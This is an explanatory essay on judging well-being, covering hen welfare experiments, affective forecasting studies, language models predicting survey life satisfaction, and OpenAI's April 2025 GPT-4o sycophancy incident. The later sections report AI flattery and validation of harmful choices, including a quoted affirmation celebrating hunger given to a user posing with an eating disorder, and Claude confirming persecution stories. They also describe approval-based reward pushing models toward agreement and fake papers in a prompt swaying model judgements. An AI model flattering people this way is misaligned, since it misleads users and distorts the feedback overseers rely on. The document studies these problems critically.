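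Paul and colleagues found no link between optimism and the other signs of welfare, and concluded that their measures did not converge on one precise state. Better measurement might reduce the disagreement, but some could remain because the measures may track different things. Blood sugar and pulse mainly reflect how a hen feels, her choices what she wants, and her bones how well her body works. Anyone who combined them into a single score would have to decide how much each should count, which no experiment on hens can settle.

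### Where people differ from hens

People misjudged which floor would suit a hen when they relied on imagination, then found their mistake through an experiment that no hen could have designed. A superintelligence might likewise misjudge human lives when it relied on imagination, then find its mistakes by methods that people would never have thought of. This gives people some reason to listen to a superintelligence that tests its verdicts, and to be warier of one that doesn't. But the researchers ran their tests because they cared what hens wanted. A farmer could have used the same skills to find out only which floor broke the fewest eggs, and the hens could not have made him consider what they wanted.

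People can speak, argue and refuse. A person in Hughes and Black's cage could have said that all four floors were horrible and asked for grass. She could have explained that she chose the netting only because the other side was draughty, and asked what her feet would be like in five years. Her answers would sometimes be wrong, since people also misjudge lives they haven't led, such as life with a serious illness. But if someone misread her choice, she could correct them before they acted on it.

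Speech also makes people easier to influence. The Brambell Committee could not have persuaded a hen to prefer rectangular mesh, so her choice was fairly independent of the committee's opinion. A superintelligence could persuade people, so for some questions it might learn more by watching what they did before it told them its opinion.

People also care about things they will never experience, such as what happens to their children after they die. A maze cannot test these preferences, because it compares only what someone finds at the end of each arm. A hen's choice matters mainly as evidence of what is good for her. A person's refusal may be evidence of the same kind, but many people think it also limits what anyone may do to her, even when she is wrong about what is good for her.

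## Speed dates and illness: how well people foresee their own enjoyment

People who refuse a change they have never tried are usually relying on a guess about how it would feel. Psychologists call this guess an affective forecast and can test it by asking people how they feel after the event. If people often guess wrong about their own enjoyment, they have a reason to listen to a mind that guesses better.

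### Five minutes with a stranger

People can try to predict whether they will enjoy something by imagining it or by asking someone who has already done it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert calls the second method surrogation, because the other person acts as a surrogate, or stand-in. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) compared the methods in two experiments on students.

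In the first, each woman went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Of the 33 women, 25 seem to have made forecasts, while the other eight supplied a first rating of each man. Before her date, each forecaster predicted how much she would enjoy it on a 100-point scale. Some had a photograph of the man and a short profile. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), the profile gave his name, age, height and home town, and his favourite film, sport, book, song, food and college class. The others had only another woman's rating of her own date with him. Forecasts based on that rating were 49% closer to how much the women enjoyed their dates.

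Before meeting the man, each woman also saw the information she had missed, so all the women began their dates knowing the same things. After the date, 75% thought the profile would have given them the more accurate forecast of how it went, and 84% thought a profile would do so for a future date with a different man.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and expected another student to use it to classify them as personality type A (flattering), B (neutral) or C (unpleasant). Half the students read full descriptions of the types before predicting how they would feel. The rest learned only how one earlier student had felt about being called a C. The researchers then told everyone that they were a C. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, knowing the earlier student's reaction reduced prediction error by 63%. A separate group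 of 63 students, who only heard about the experiment, expected the descriptions to be much more useful than the earlier student's reaction.

The speed-date result is less surprising than it sounds, because a man's height and favourite film are poor evidence of whether he is good company, and the other woman had spent five minutes with him. The second experiment is harder to explain this way, because the students who read the descriptions had seen the words that would later upset them. But the rating may also have affected the speed dates themselves. All the women had seen it by the time they sat down, and a high rating could have put them in a better mood or made them more generous in their own ratings. A forecast that copied the rating would then have come true partly because of the rating. The researchers could have ruled this out by hiding the rating from some of the women until after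 the date.

### What imagination leaves out

According to Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Why the brain talks to itself*, people predict how much they will enjoy an event by imagining it and noticing how that makes them feel. The prediction goes wrong when the imagined event differs from the real one. In an example from *Using emotion to guide decisions*, someone looking forward to a beach holiday pictures the sun setting over the sea and forgets the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. When someone just back from the beach rates the holiday, their rating takes the sunburn into account, even if they don't mention it.

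*My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes an experiment in which people received a prize and then had to do a tedious task. A later group, who knew they would do the same, predicted how they would feel. Those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted accurately, while those who knew what the prize was predicted poorly, probably because they thought about the prize and neglected the task.

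People also overlook their own emotional recovery when they imagine bad events. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out that people make sense of such events and get over them faster than they expect. Someone imagining a serious illness tends to picture the day of the diagnosis, but a patient who has been ill for two years spends much of the time thinking about everyday things, such as lunch or the neighbours.

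Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reviews the errors people make when predicting their own feelings. People are very good at predicting whether an event will feel pleasant or unpleasant, but they usually overestimate how strongly they will feel. This intensity bias comes largely from concentrating on one feature of a situation. Americans in California and the Midwest both rated their satisfaction with life at about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to 5, yet both groups expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians liked their weather better, but it mattered less to their lives as a whole than people assumed. Kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, but a year after the operation they put the improvement at 15.

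People also expect their feelings to last longer than they do, which psychologists call durability bias. A related mistake is to expect strong feelings to outlast mild ones. In one experiment, people predicted that they would dislike someone for longer after a bad insult than after a slight one, but the opposite happened. People work at getting over a bad insult but may not think a small one is worth the trouble.

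Projection bias is people's tendency to assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Hungry shoppers buy food that wasn't on their list, and smokers who have just had a cigarette underestimate how much they will want the next one. People make similar mistakes about others. Charity donors guessed that homeless people would rate the importance of physical needs, such as food, at 8.8 out of 10 and psychological needs, such as a sense of purpose, at 6.8. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

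People often mispredict their feelings, but the errors are often small. In one study reported in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people expected to rate their happiness at 7.05 if someone accepted their offer, but rated it at 6.35 when this happened. The direction of the error also varies. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the usual conclusion, that people get the intensity of their feelings wrong, "too simple", because some studies find underestimates and others find accurate forecasts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans predicted very accurately, even years ahead, how strongly they would feel about them.

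Most of this research concerns unusual events, but Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 Australian adults every evening for a week how they would feel the next day. On average, they overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points out of 100. They overestimated their negative feelings for the week by more, predicting about 40 and later reporting about 32. They were less accurate about how their days would differ. When someone predicted a day ten points better than usual for them, it turned out about three points better. So people seem to know roughly how happy they usually are, but not how much a particular change will matter, which is what they need to know to make a decision.

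### Who is right about life with an illness

The largest errors concern illness and disability. Patients with kidney failure may spend about four hours, three days a week, attached to a dialysis machine that cleans their blood. In one study that the Happier Lives Institute review describes, dialysis patients reported an average mood of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, and healthy people reported 0.8. The healthy people thought their mood on dialysis would be −0.4. The patients also overestimated the difference, predicting that their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy.

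Other conditions give similar results. People with diabetes, asthma, epilepsy and other long-term illnesses rated their happiness at 5.9 out of 9, against 6.3 for healthy people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Healthy people had guessed 3.9. Knowing someone with a disability seems to make these guesses more accurate. People who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were in a good mood 32% of the time, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 53%.

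Some conditions, such as depression, may be worse than outsiders think. People generally adapt to paraplegia better than to depression, although they expect the reverse. A wheelchair user can forget about the wheelchair during a good film, but someone who is depressed may be unable to enjoy the film.

These findings don't settle whether the patients or the healthy people are right. One explanation is that patients adapt and healthy people fail to foresee it. Walsh and Ayton report that healthy people made less gloomy forecasts after exercises that drew their attention to adaptation, while exercises reminding them of the rest of life had little effect. Further evidence comes from patients who had surgery to divert the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Those who could later have the operation reversed were less satisfied with life than those who could not. Perhaps the patients with reversible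 operations did not get used to their new lives because they were waiting for their old ones to resume.

Alternatively, patients may use the rating scale differently. A woman who would once have called a day without pain a 5 might call it an 8 after a year of bad days, even though it felt the same. According to the Happier Lives Institute review, this is unlikely to be a serious problem, but transplant patients did remember their lives before the operation as much worse than they had rated them at the time. They may have remembered badly or used the scale more generously while they were ill, and it is impossible to tell which from the two ratings alone.

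Patients might also have come to expect less. Suppose a man who used to climb mountains now calls it a good week when he reaches the end of his garden. If he enjoys the garden as much as he enjoyed the mountains, a hedonist should say he has lost nothing. If he is content only because he has stopped hoping for anything better, he is like the sows that preferred concrete because they were used to it. An objective list theorist could think he has lost something in either case.

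Judging by the moods in the dialysis study, curing kidney failure would improve patients' moods by a tenth of a point. But patients want transplants, and those who get them report a substantially better quality of life, though the improvement is smaller than they had hoped. Healthy people probably do exaggerate how miserable patients are, but that doesn't mean the illness does patients little harm. A superintelligence that looked only at moods might conclude that curing kidney failure was hardly worth the money.

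Many governments and health services compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as some fraction of a year in good health. When that fraction comes from people imagining an illness they have never had, their forecasting errors affect which treatments patients can get. The Happier Lives Institute review recommends asking patients how they feel instead. This would avoid those errors, but someone would still have to decide whether feelings are all that a treatment should improve.

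### Why people discount other people's reports

In Gilbert's experiments, the students who made the best predictions knew almost nothing about the event. Outside a laboratory, people nearly always know something about it, and Walsh and Ayton tested whether people would still use others' reports in that case. They asked 591 people, almost all of them students, to imagine that a doctor had just diagnosed them with kidney disease, and to predict how happy they would be a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten real patients had rated their own happiness at an average of 6.5.

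Those who read only a description of the disease and its treatment, dialysis, predicted 3.83. Those who knew the patients' average rating but not the name of the illness predicted 5.69, and those who had both the description and the average predicted 4.36. Knowing the average therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the description-only prediction and the patients' own ratings when people had no other information, but only about 20% when they had also read the description.

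Walsh and Ayton tested several explanations for this. They invented an illness called piciloma so that nobody would have prior ideas about it, but people still gave the reports less weight when they also had a description. Increasing the number of patients behind the average from ten to 1,000 made no detectable difference. When the researchers made up a very low average of 2.5, people predicted about 3.2 for themselves, so they were not simply assuming they would cope worse than others.

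Nobody in these studies fell ill, so some of the predictions may have been right. Walsh and Ayton treat 6.5 as the best estimate of how the students would have felt, but it came from only ten patients, who may have been much older than the students' average age of 21. Self-reported happiness tends to rise with age, so a student might reasonably have expected to feel worse than the patients. Giving 1,000 patients no more weight than ten is harder to defend.

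If a superintelligence told people they would be content in a life many others had already tried, they would probably discount its forecast in the same way, however many reports it had from those others. Their disbelief would then be only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.

### Forecasting without feelings

The women who relied on a stranger's rating copied her number without knowing what her date had been like. A machine that had never enjoyed anything could have done this just as well. For forecasts of this kind, it matters much less that a superintelligence might lack the relevant experience, like the colour scientist who has never seen red. Researchers have begun to test language models as forecasters of people's satisfaction with life.

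Bownds (2009), in a blog post also called *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, quotes the condition that Gilbert and his colleagues attach to their result. Other people's reports are the better guide when people differ little and imagination errs a lot, and the worse guide when the reverse is true. A simple model makes this more exact. Suppose that people's enjoyment of some event typically differs from the average by s points. Someone who uses the average of n strangers' honest ratings as a forecast will typically be wrong by

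s × √(1 + 1/n).

If s is 10, one stranger gives an error of about 14 points and a hundred strangers give an error of about 10. A person whose imagination is typically wrong by 12 points should therefore ignore one stranger but believe a hundred. A million strangers would be hardly any better than a hundred, because the remaining error comes from how this person differs from everyone else. Reducing it further requires reports from people who react as this person does.

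Gilbert thinks people differ less than they suppose. He told Lambert, in *Pleasure by Proxy*, that if two random people ranked every human experience from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%, since everyone prefers ice cream to gall-bladder surgery. That may be so, but people usually choose between more similar options, such as two jobs or two cities, and these may differ less from each other than the people choosing between them do.

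Knowing whom to ask is not easy either. A report to the National Science Foundation on later work in the same project found that people trusted their friends' reactions more than strangers', although both were equally useful. Friends may be alike in ways that have little to do with what they enjoy. A superintelligence with records of millions of lives could find out which similarities mattered and match each person with others who had reacted similarly to many things. This would be an advantage over both imagination and a neighbour's advice, and it wouldn't require unusual insight into what is good.

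But the method depends on somebody having already lived that life. In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) conclude from a meta-analysis that people forecast their happiness after life-changing experiences about as accurately as after others, but these were experiences, such as serious illness, that other people had already had. A superintelligence's most interesting proposals might involve experiences nobody has had. If it offered to merge the memories of forty friends, it would have nobody to ask, though it could at least consult the few people who already sleep very little before offering to let everyone thrive on three hours' sleep.

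The superintelligence might rely instead on a theory of how feelings arise, and point out that the theory had correctly predicted how people would feel about marriages, illnesses and new jobs. That would be good evidence about anything that works in the same way, but people might be unable to tell whether merged memories work that way. Volunteers could try merging memories and report back, but their ratings after a month would not show what the tenth year would be like.

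## Language models estimating life satisfaction in 64 countries

Language models learn from text that includes a great deal about marriages, jobs and illnesses, and much of the research on what makes people happy. They might therefore be able to judge how someone's life is going without asking them. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on people who had already reported how satisfied they were with their lives.

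The people had taken part in the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples in many countries the same questions. The researchers picked 1,000 people at random from each of 64 countries and turned each person's answers into a written profile that gave their country and up to 46 other facts, such as their age, income, health, religion, trust in the police and how much freedom they felt they had. They then asked each model how satisfied the person was with life, from 0 to 10. The survey had used a scale from 1 to 10, but the mismatch probably did little harm, since no model answered 0.

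The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. All were small or medium-sized models from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since released much more capable ones.

### How large the errors were

For comparison, the researchers used two kinds of regression, a statistical method that weights each fact so that the predictions come as close as possible to people's answers. They scored every method by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its predictions and people's answers. Both regressions had a mean error of 1.37 points. The language models' mean errors ranged from 1.57, for GPT and LLaMA, to 1.80, for Gemma.

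People's answers averaged 7.0, with a standard deviation of 2.28. If they followed a bell curve, which they do only roughly, someone who guessed 7 for everybody would be wrong by about 1.8 points on average. Compared with that guess, the regressions reduced the error by about a quarter, the best language models by about a seventh, and Gemma by almost nothing. Gemma's predictions averaged 6.0, so adding a point to all of them would probably have made them much more accurate.

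Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that the largest gap between a model and the regressions, 0.43 points, is comparable to the effect of unemployment or marriage on life satisfaction. Even the regressions were typically wrong about an individual by three times that much.

The regressions had survey data that the language models lacked. The researchers fitted the regressions to 80% of the survey, about 51,000 people, and tested them on the rest, while the language models never saw anyone's satisfaction score. The result shows that the language models' general knowledge was a worse guide than all those answers, but not that they would have done worse with the same answers. The researchers acknowledge that a lack of calibration explains part of the gap. In *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025), clinical and biomedical language models given survey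 answers rewritten as sentences were 93.74% accurate, against 93.80% for conventional machine learning, so language models don't seem to have any general handicap with this kind of data.

Still, the unequal comparison is the relevant one for a government that has never surveyed its people, because the government has no responses to fit a regression to. A superintelligence could presumably read any existing surveys.

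### What the models got wrong

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers ran the same regression on the models' predictions and on people's real answers, then compared the weights. People who feel free to choose how they live are much more satisfied than people who don't, but all four models gave this too little weight. They also underestimated how much satisfaction rises with income. Education has little connection with satisfaction once income, health and marriage are taken into account, but three of the models gave it a lot of weight. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), names Claude as the exception. The models also exaggerated the harm done by unemployment and poor health.

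The researchers think the models learned what people often write about, which isn't always what matters most to people. For example, more writing presents education as the way to a good life than describes what it is like to have no say in how one lives.

The models also made countries look too similar. After adjustment for individual circumstances, countries' life satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. Most of the models' estimates fell within half a point of the United States. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians report being more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models put them level with Americans or lower. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which presumably supply less of the text that models learn from.

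When the researchers told Claude that people in sub-Saharan countries are usually less satisfied than people elsewhere, its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe moved part of the way towards the survey results. Its predictions for Latin America, which the statement hadn't mentioned, also changed.

All the methods were least accurate for people who rated their lives 4 or lower, and the language models were less accurate for them than the regressions were. Some of this error is unavoidable. Suppose ten people have identical profiles, and nine rate their lives 7 or 8 while the tenth answers 2. A guess of 7 or 8 is nearly right for the nine and wrong by at least five points for the tenth. The tenth person may have just lost a child, which the survey didn't ask about. Even a more skilled judge would need to know more about that person than the 46 facts.

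### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

The researchers also tested how the models handled unfamiliar influences on well-being. They had another AI system write fake research papers reporting that one imaginary habit made people more satisfied with life and another made them less satisfied. In one case, the good habit was listening to unicorn voices daily and the bad one was having a dinosaur companion. The researchers put the papers in the prompt and asked the models to predict the life satisfaction of people from the survey, with one imaginary habit added to each profile.

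Some profiles included habits that the papers had not mentioned and that fell between the unicorn voices and the dinosaur in meaning, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. GPT, Gemma and LLaMA predicted the most satisfaction for habits close to the unicorn voices and steadily less for habits closer to the dinosaur. The pattern reversed when the papers made the opposite claim, and it did not appear when the papers were about unrelated habits. Claude's predictions showed the same tendency, but too weakly to distinguish from chance.

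The experiment doesn't quite establish Pataranutaporn and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on linguistic similarity rather than an understanding of concepts. Someone who believed that unicorn voices make people happy could reasonably infer, from the meaning of the words, that messages from other mythical beings would too. A sharper test would use phrases that look alike but mean different things, such as "hears unicorn voices daily" and "hears daily that unicorns have no voices", which a model that relied on wording would treat alike.

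In the experiment, a few fake papers changed the estimates that three of the models gave of how satisfied people were, so anyone who can choose what such a model reads can influence its judgements.

Newer evidence suggests that wording matters. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) examines how good or bad models say it would feel to win or lose sums of money, such as £20. It describes the relation between outcomes and reported feelings as malleable and possibly dependent on how the researcher asks.

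### Newer models

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), by Powdthavee, who also worked on the 64-country study, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models were given the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries. In the survey, satisfaction rose by 0.217 points with each step up a ten-step income scale. In the models' estimates, it rose by 0.239 to 0.284 points, a slight overestimate, whereas the older models had underestimated the rise. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier study controlled for other facts about people when it measured the effect of income.

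The newer models still made people look too similar. Among people on the same income step, answers typically had a standard deviation of 2.17 points, and the standard deviation of the models' predictions was 24% to 60% smaller. Powdthavee found that regression predictions were also too close together, as one would expect from any method that makes a single best guess about each person. All six models did reproduce the broad pattern that poorer people's answers vary more than richer people's.

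Powdthavee measured slopes and spreads, not the average error, so his results don't show whether newer models predict individuals better. He also told the models to answer with a single number and turned off extended reasoning in some of them, and they might have done better with more time to reason.

Other recent studies suggest that models are more accurate about groups than about the individuals in them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) asked four models to predict individual people's survey answers and compared them with a simple lookup based on demographic facts. On an American survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time and the best model only matched it. On questions from the World Values Survey, one model was right 17% of the time, compared with 39% for the lookup.

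Models do better when they know more about someone. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person using a lot of information about them. One set of twins, given more than 500 of each person's answers, predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy. That was about 88% of the rate at which people agreed with their own earlier answers when asked the same questions again, which implies that people agreed with themselves only about 82% of the time. Some of the twins' mistakes may therefore reflect people's inconsistency.

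A model's predictions can be accurate on average while reflecting little about each person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from what they had written, and found that many predictions stayed close to typical scores. Such predictions can have a low average error because most people are fairly typical.

These studies mostly concern opinions, personality and satisfaction with life as a whole. Day-to-day enjoyment may be harder to forecast. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to estimate how people feel from what they write over time. Language models were good at judging someone's mood from what they had just written. Recent mood scores were more useful for predicting how the mood would change next, and the text added little. A superintelligence that recommended a new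 way of life would be predicting how people's moods would change.

### When the answer key may be wrong

Every study so far has treated what people say about themselves as the correct answer. Suppose a man rates his life 8 because his wife is listening to the interview, and a model estimates 5 from how he writes about his evenings. The test would count this as a three-point error, but would count no error if the model had predicted his polite answer of 8. Such a test cannot show that a model's estimates are more accurate than people's own ratings, because it counts every disagreement as the model's mistake.

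Scoring estimates against people's own answers may even reward a judge for reproducing the mistakes in those answers. Suppose everyone in some country adds a point to their answer out of good manners. A regression fitted to that country's answers will add the point too, while a judge who knew exactly how satisfied people were would be marked wrong about all of them. This could explain some of the regressions' lead in the 64-country study, but the study can't measure how much.

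The high scores in Latin America raise the same doubt. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that such differences between countries are genuine because they recur across surveys, but a lasting habit among people in Mexico of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern. The survey data used to score the models may also contain simpler errors. Powdthavee left Iraq out of his main comparison of countries because many Iraqis' recorded satisfaction was nearly identical to their recorded position on the income scale. If that was a mistake in the data, some of the models' worst errors about Iraqis may not have been errors.

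Pataranutaporn and colleagues accept that a model might occasionally detect something about a person's well-being that the person misreports, but they hold that only people's own reports can reveal how they experience their lives. This is nearly right if well-being is simply satisfaction with one's life, because a sincere and careful answer could hardly be mistaken. On other theories, a sincere person might still be a poor judge of their own well-being.

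To test whether a judge knows better than a person, researchers need a standard other than the person's present answer. One option is to use a later answer. Suppose a nurse is thinking of becoming a teacher and predicts that she will rate her life 8 a year after the move. The judge predicts 6, and the researchers keep its forecast secret so that it can't influence her. If she makes the move and rates her life 6 a year later, the judge was right. One case could be luck, but if the judge's forecasts were closer to the later ratings than people's own in thousands of cases, people would have a reason to trust its forecasts over theirs, especially as they are known to misjudge how much a change will affect them.

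Her answer would still not show whether she should have stayed in nursing. To find that out, researchers could recruit undecided people and randomly choose which of them get the judge's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial of this kind with 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than the control group's.

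This design could have shown that GPT-4o gave people better advice than they would have given themselves, and it didn't. But a single conversation may be too little, and a few weeks is too short for the benefits of a career change to appear. When researchers measure the effects can make a large difference. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial comparing AI systems that tried to form a relationship with the user with systems that didn't. People felt more positive after talking to the relationship-seeking systems, but the effect faded with repeated conversations and brought no lasting improvement in well-being. Researchers who measured only the first conversation would have judged those systems more favourably.

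Researchers could also look for signs that don't depend on how people rate their lives, as Nicol and her colleagues did with hens. Suppose two men both rate their lives 7, but the judge gives one of them a 4. If men marked down like this are more likely than others who answered 7 to seek treatment for depression over the next year, the judge's ratings reflect something that the men's own answers left out. A quicker check would be to interview people face to face and then have them answer again anonymously. If a judge shown only the face-to-face answers gave ratings closer to the anonymous answers than the face-to-face ones were, it would have corrected for some of the politeness in the interviews.

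None of these designs would work if the judge and the person disagreed about what makes a life good. Powdthavee found that when he raised the income in a profile by one step and changed nothing else, Claude Sonnet 5 raised its prediction by 0.154 points. Researchers could check that figure by giving people money and later asking how satisfied they were, but they could not use this method to check a claim that a satisfied man was wasting his life.

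## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval as a measure of what is good for people

Someone who rates their life as a whole has had years to form an opinion of it. Companies that build language models also use much quicker judgements. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these marks in training. A thumbs-up means that someone liked the answer when they read it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged them to do things that could hurt them.

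### What OpenAI changed and what it missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which about 500 million people a week were then using through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call such excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

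By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

To update a model, OpenAI has it answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, changes to the model's memory of users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,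 an earlier and shorter account, attributed the mistake to too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights of the signals, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation.

Before its release, the update did well on standard sets of questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of everyone else. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

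The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. If training makes answers more likeable, a test of whether people like them will show an improvement, even if the answers have become worse in other ways. The expert testers noticed that something was wrong, though they couldn't say exactly what, because they were judging the model by a different standard.

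### How rewarding approval teaches flattery

Suppose a woman has been unfair to her sister in a quarrel and asks ChatGPT whether she was. A frank answer would kindly tell her that she was and suggest how to apologise, while a flattering one would tell her that she had stood up for herself. She rates the answer before she has spoken to her sister, so her rating mostly reflects how the answer made her feel and can't take into account what happens when she follows the advice.

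Now suppose that the training score for an answer is

w × q + (1 − w) × a,

where q is its score on the main reward signal, a is the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up, and w is the weight of the main signal. With invented numbers, the frank answer has a q of 0.8 and an a of 0.6, and the flattering answer has a q of 0.5 and an a of 0.85. If w is 0.8, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.57. If w falls to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.71 to 0.68. The company has not decided to reward flattery and its main signal still favours the frank answer, but training now pushes the model the other way.

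Training repeats this over a huge number of answers and strengthens whatever the high-scoring ones have in common. Good advice about a sister has little in common with good advice about a mortgage, but agreeing with the user helps both score well. A model can therefore learn a general habit of agreeing more easily than it can learn to be useful on every subject. This can happen without the model intending to please people or anyone at the company wanting it to.

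OpenAI could avoid this by ignoring users' ratings, but it would lose information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ratings may also be only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early research that found larger language models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones did. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that preferences are not to blame, and looks for sycophancy at different stages of training. One of its tests is to challenge a model that has answered correctly and check whether it switches to a wrong answer.

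### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed these actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the selected writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

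The 51% figure is limited evidence that the models lean towards agreement. The researchers picked posts on which the forum had condemned the writer, so the models could disagree with the forum only by being more lenient. A model that judged conflicts at random would also have sided with many of these writers. Testing the models on posts where the forum had backed the writer would show whether they made as many mistakes in the other direction. The comparison with people's answers to general requests for advice is better evidence.

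Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which forum users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of messages with an AI system, which the researchers had set up to flatter some participants and criticise others.

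Participants who received flattering advice were more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who received criticism. Their willingness was 21% to 28% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, in the real ones. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

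Participants nevertheless rated the flattering advice 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to come back with similar questions. Some described the flattering system as "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. A company that chose between the two versions by asking users which they liked would have chosen the flattering one.

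These experiments don't show that flattery made anyone's life worse. Nobody followed the participants to see whether their friendships suffered. Nobody knew who had been in the wrong in the real conflicts either, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral advice for comparison, so criticism may account for part of the difference by making people more apologetic. But people who ask whether they were in the wrong presumably want to know, and they can't find out from a system whose answer is nearly always no. A desire theorist can therefore object to flattery even if it does no further harm.

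### Flattery outside the laboratory

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used automated tools to examine 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude. It looked for ones that might leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some severe cases, Claude had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, people asked what to say to a partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged.

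In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher proportion of thumbs-ups than conversations in general. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who rate conversations may not be typical, and the study can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer. Still, it found the same pattern as Cheng's experiments, in a different company's product and among people who had chosen to ask for help.

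The share of rated conversations with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed.

Sycophancy also varies with how people ask. *SyPS* (2026) tests whether models give different answers when users sound confident or distressed, or seem to want reassurance. It concludes that tests with neutrally worded questions may underestimate the problem, because real users seldom write neutrally. *Social Priors* (2026) describes research that may explain this variation. The research found that sycophancy depends on what a model assumes about the user, most commonly that the user wants validation. A model could therefore pass a test of neutrally worded questions and still flatter the people least able to judge its advice.

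People noticed GPT-4o's flattery quickly, partly because it was crude. Compliments are less convincing when people get one for every question, or learn that the model praises everyone else's business plan too. A superintelligence trained on approval might flatter each person in the way they would find hardest to recognise.

### Agreement that a persuader can produce

A system can get a person to agree with it through flattery, by changing its answer to suit them, or through persuasion, by keeping its answer and changing their mind. In either case, their agreement may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

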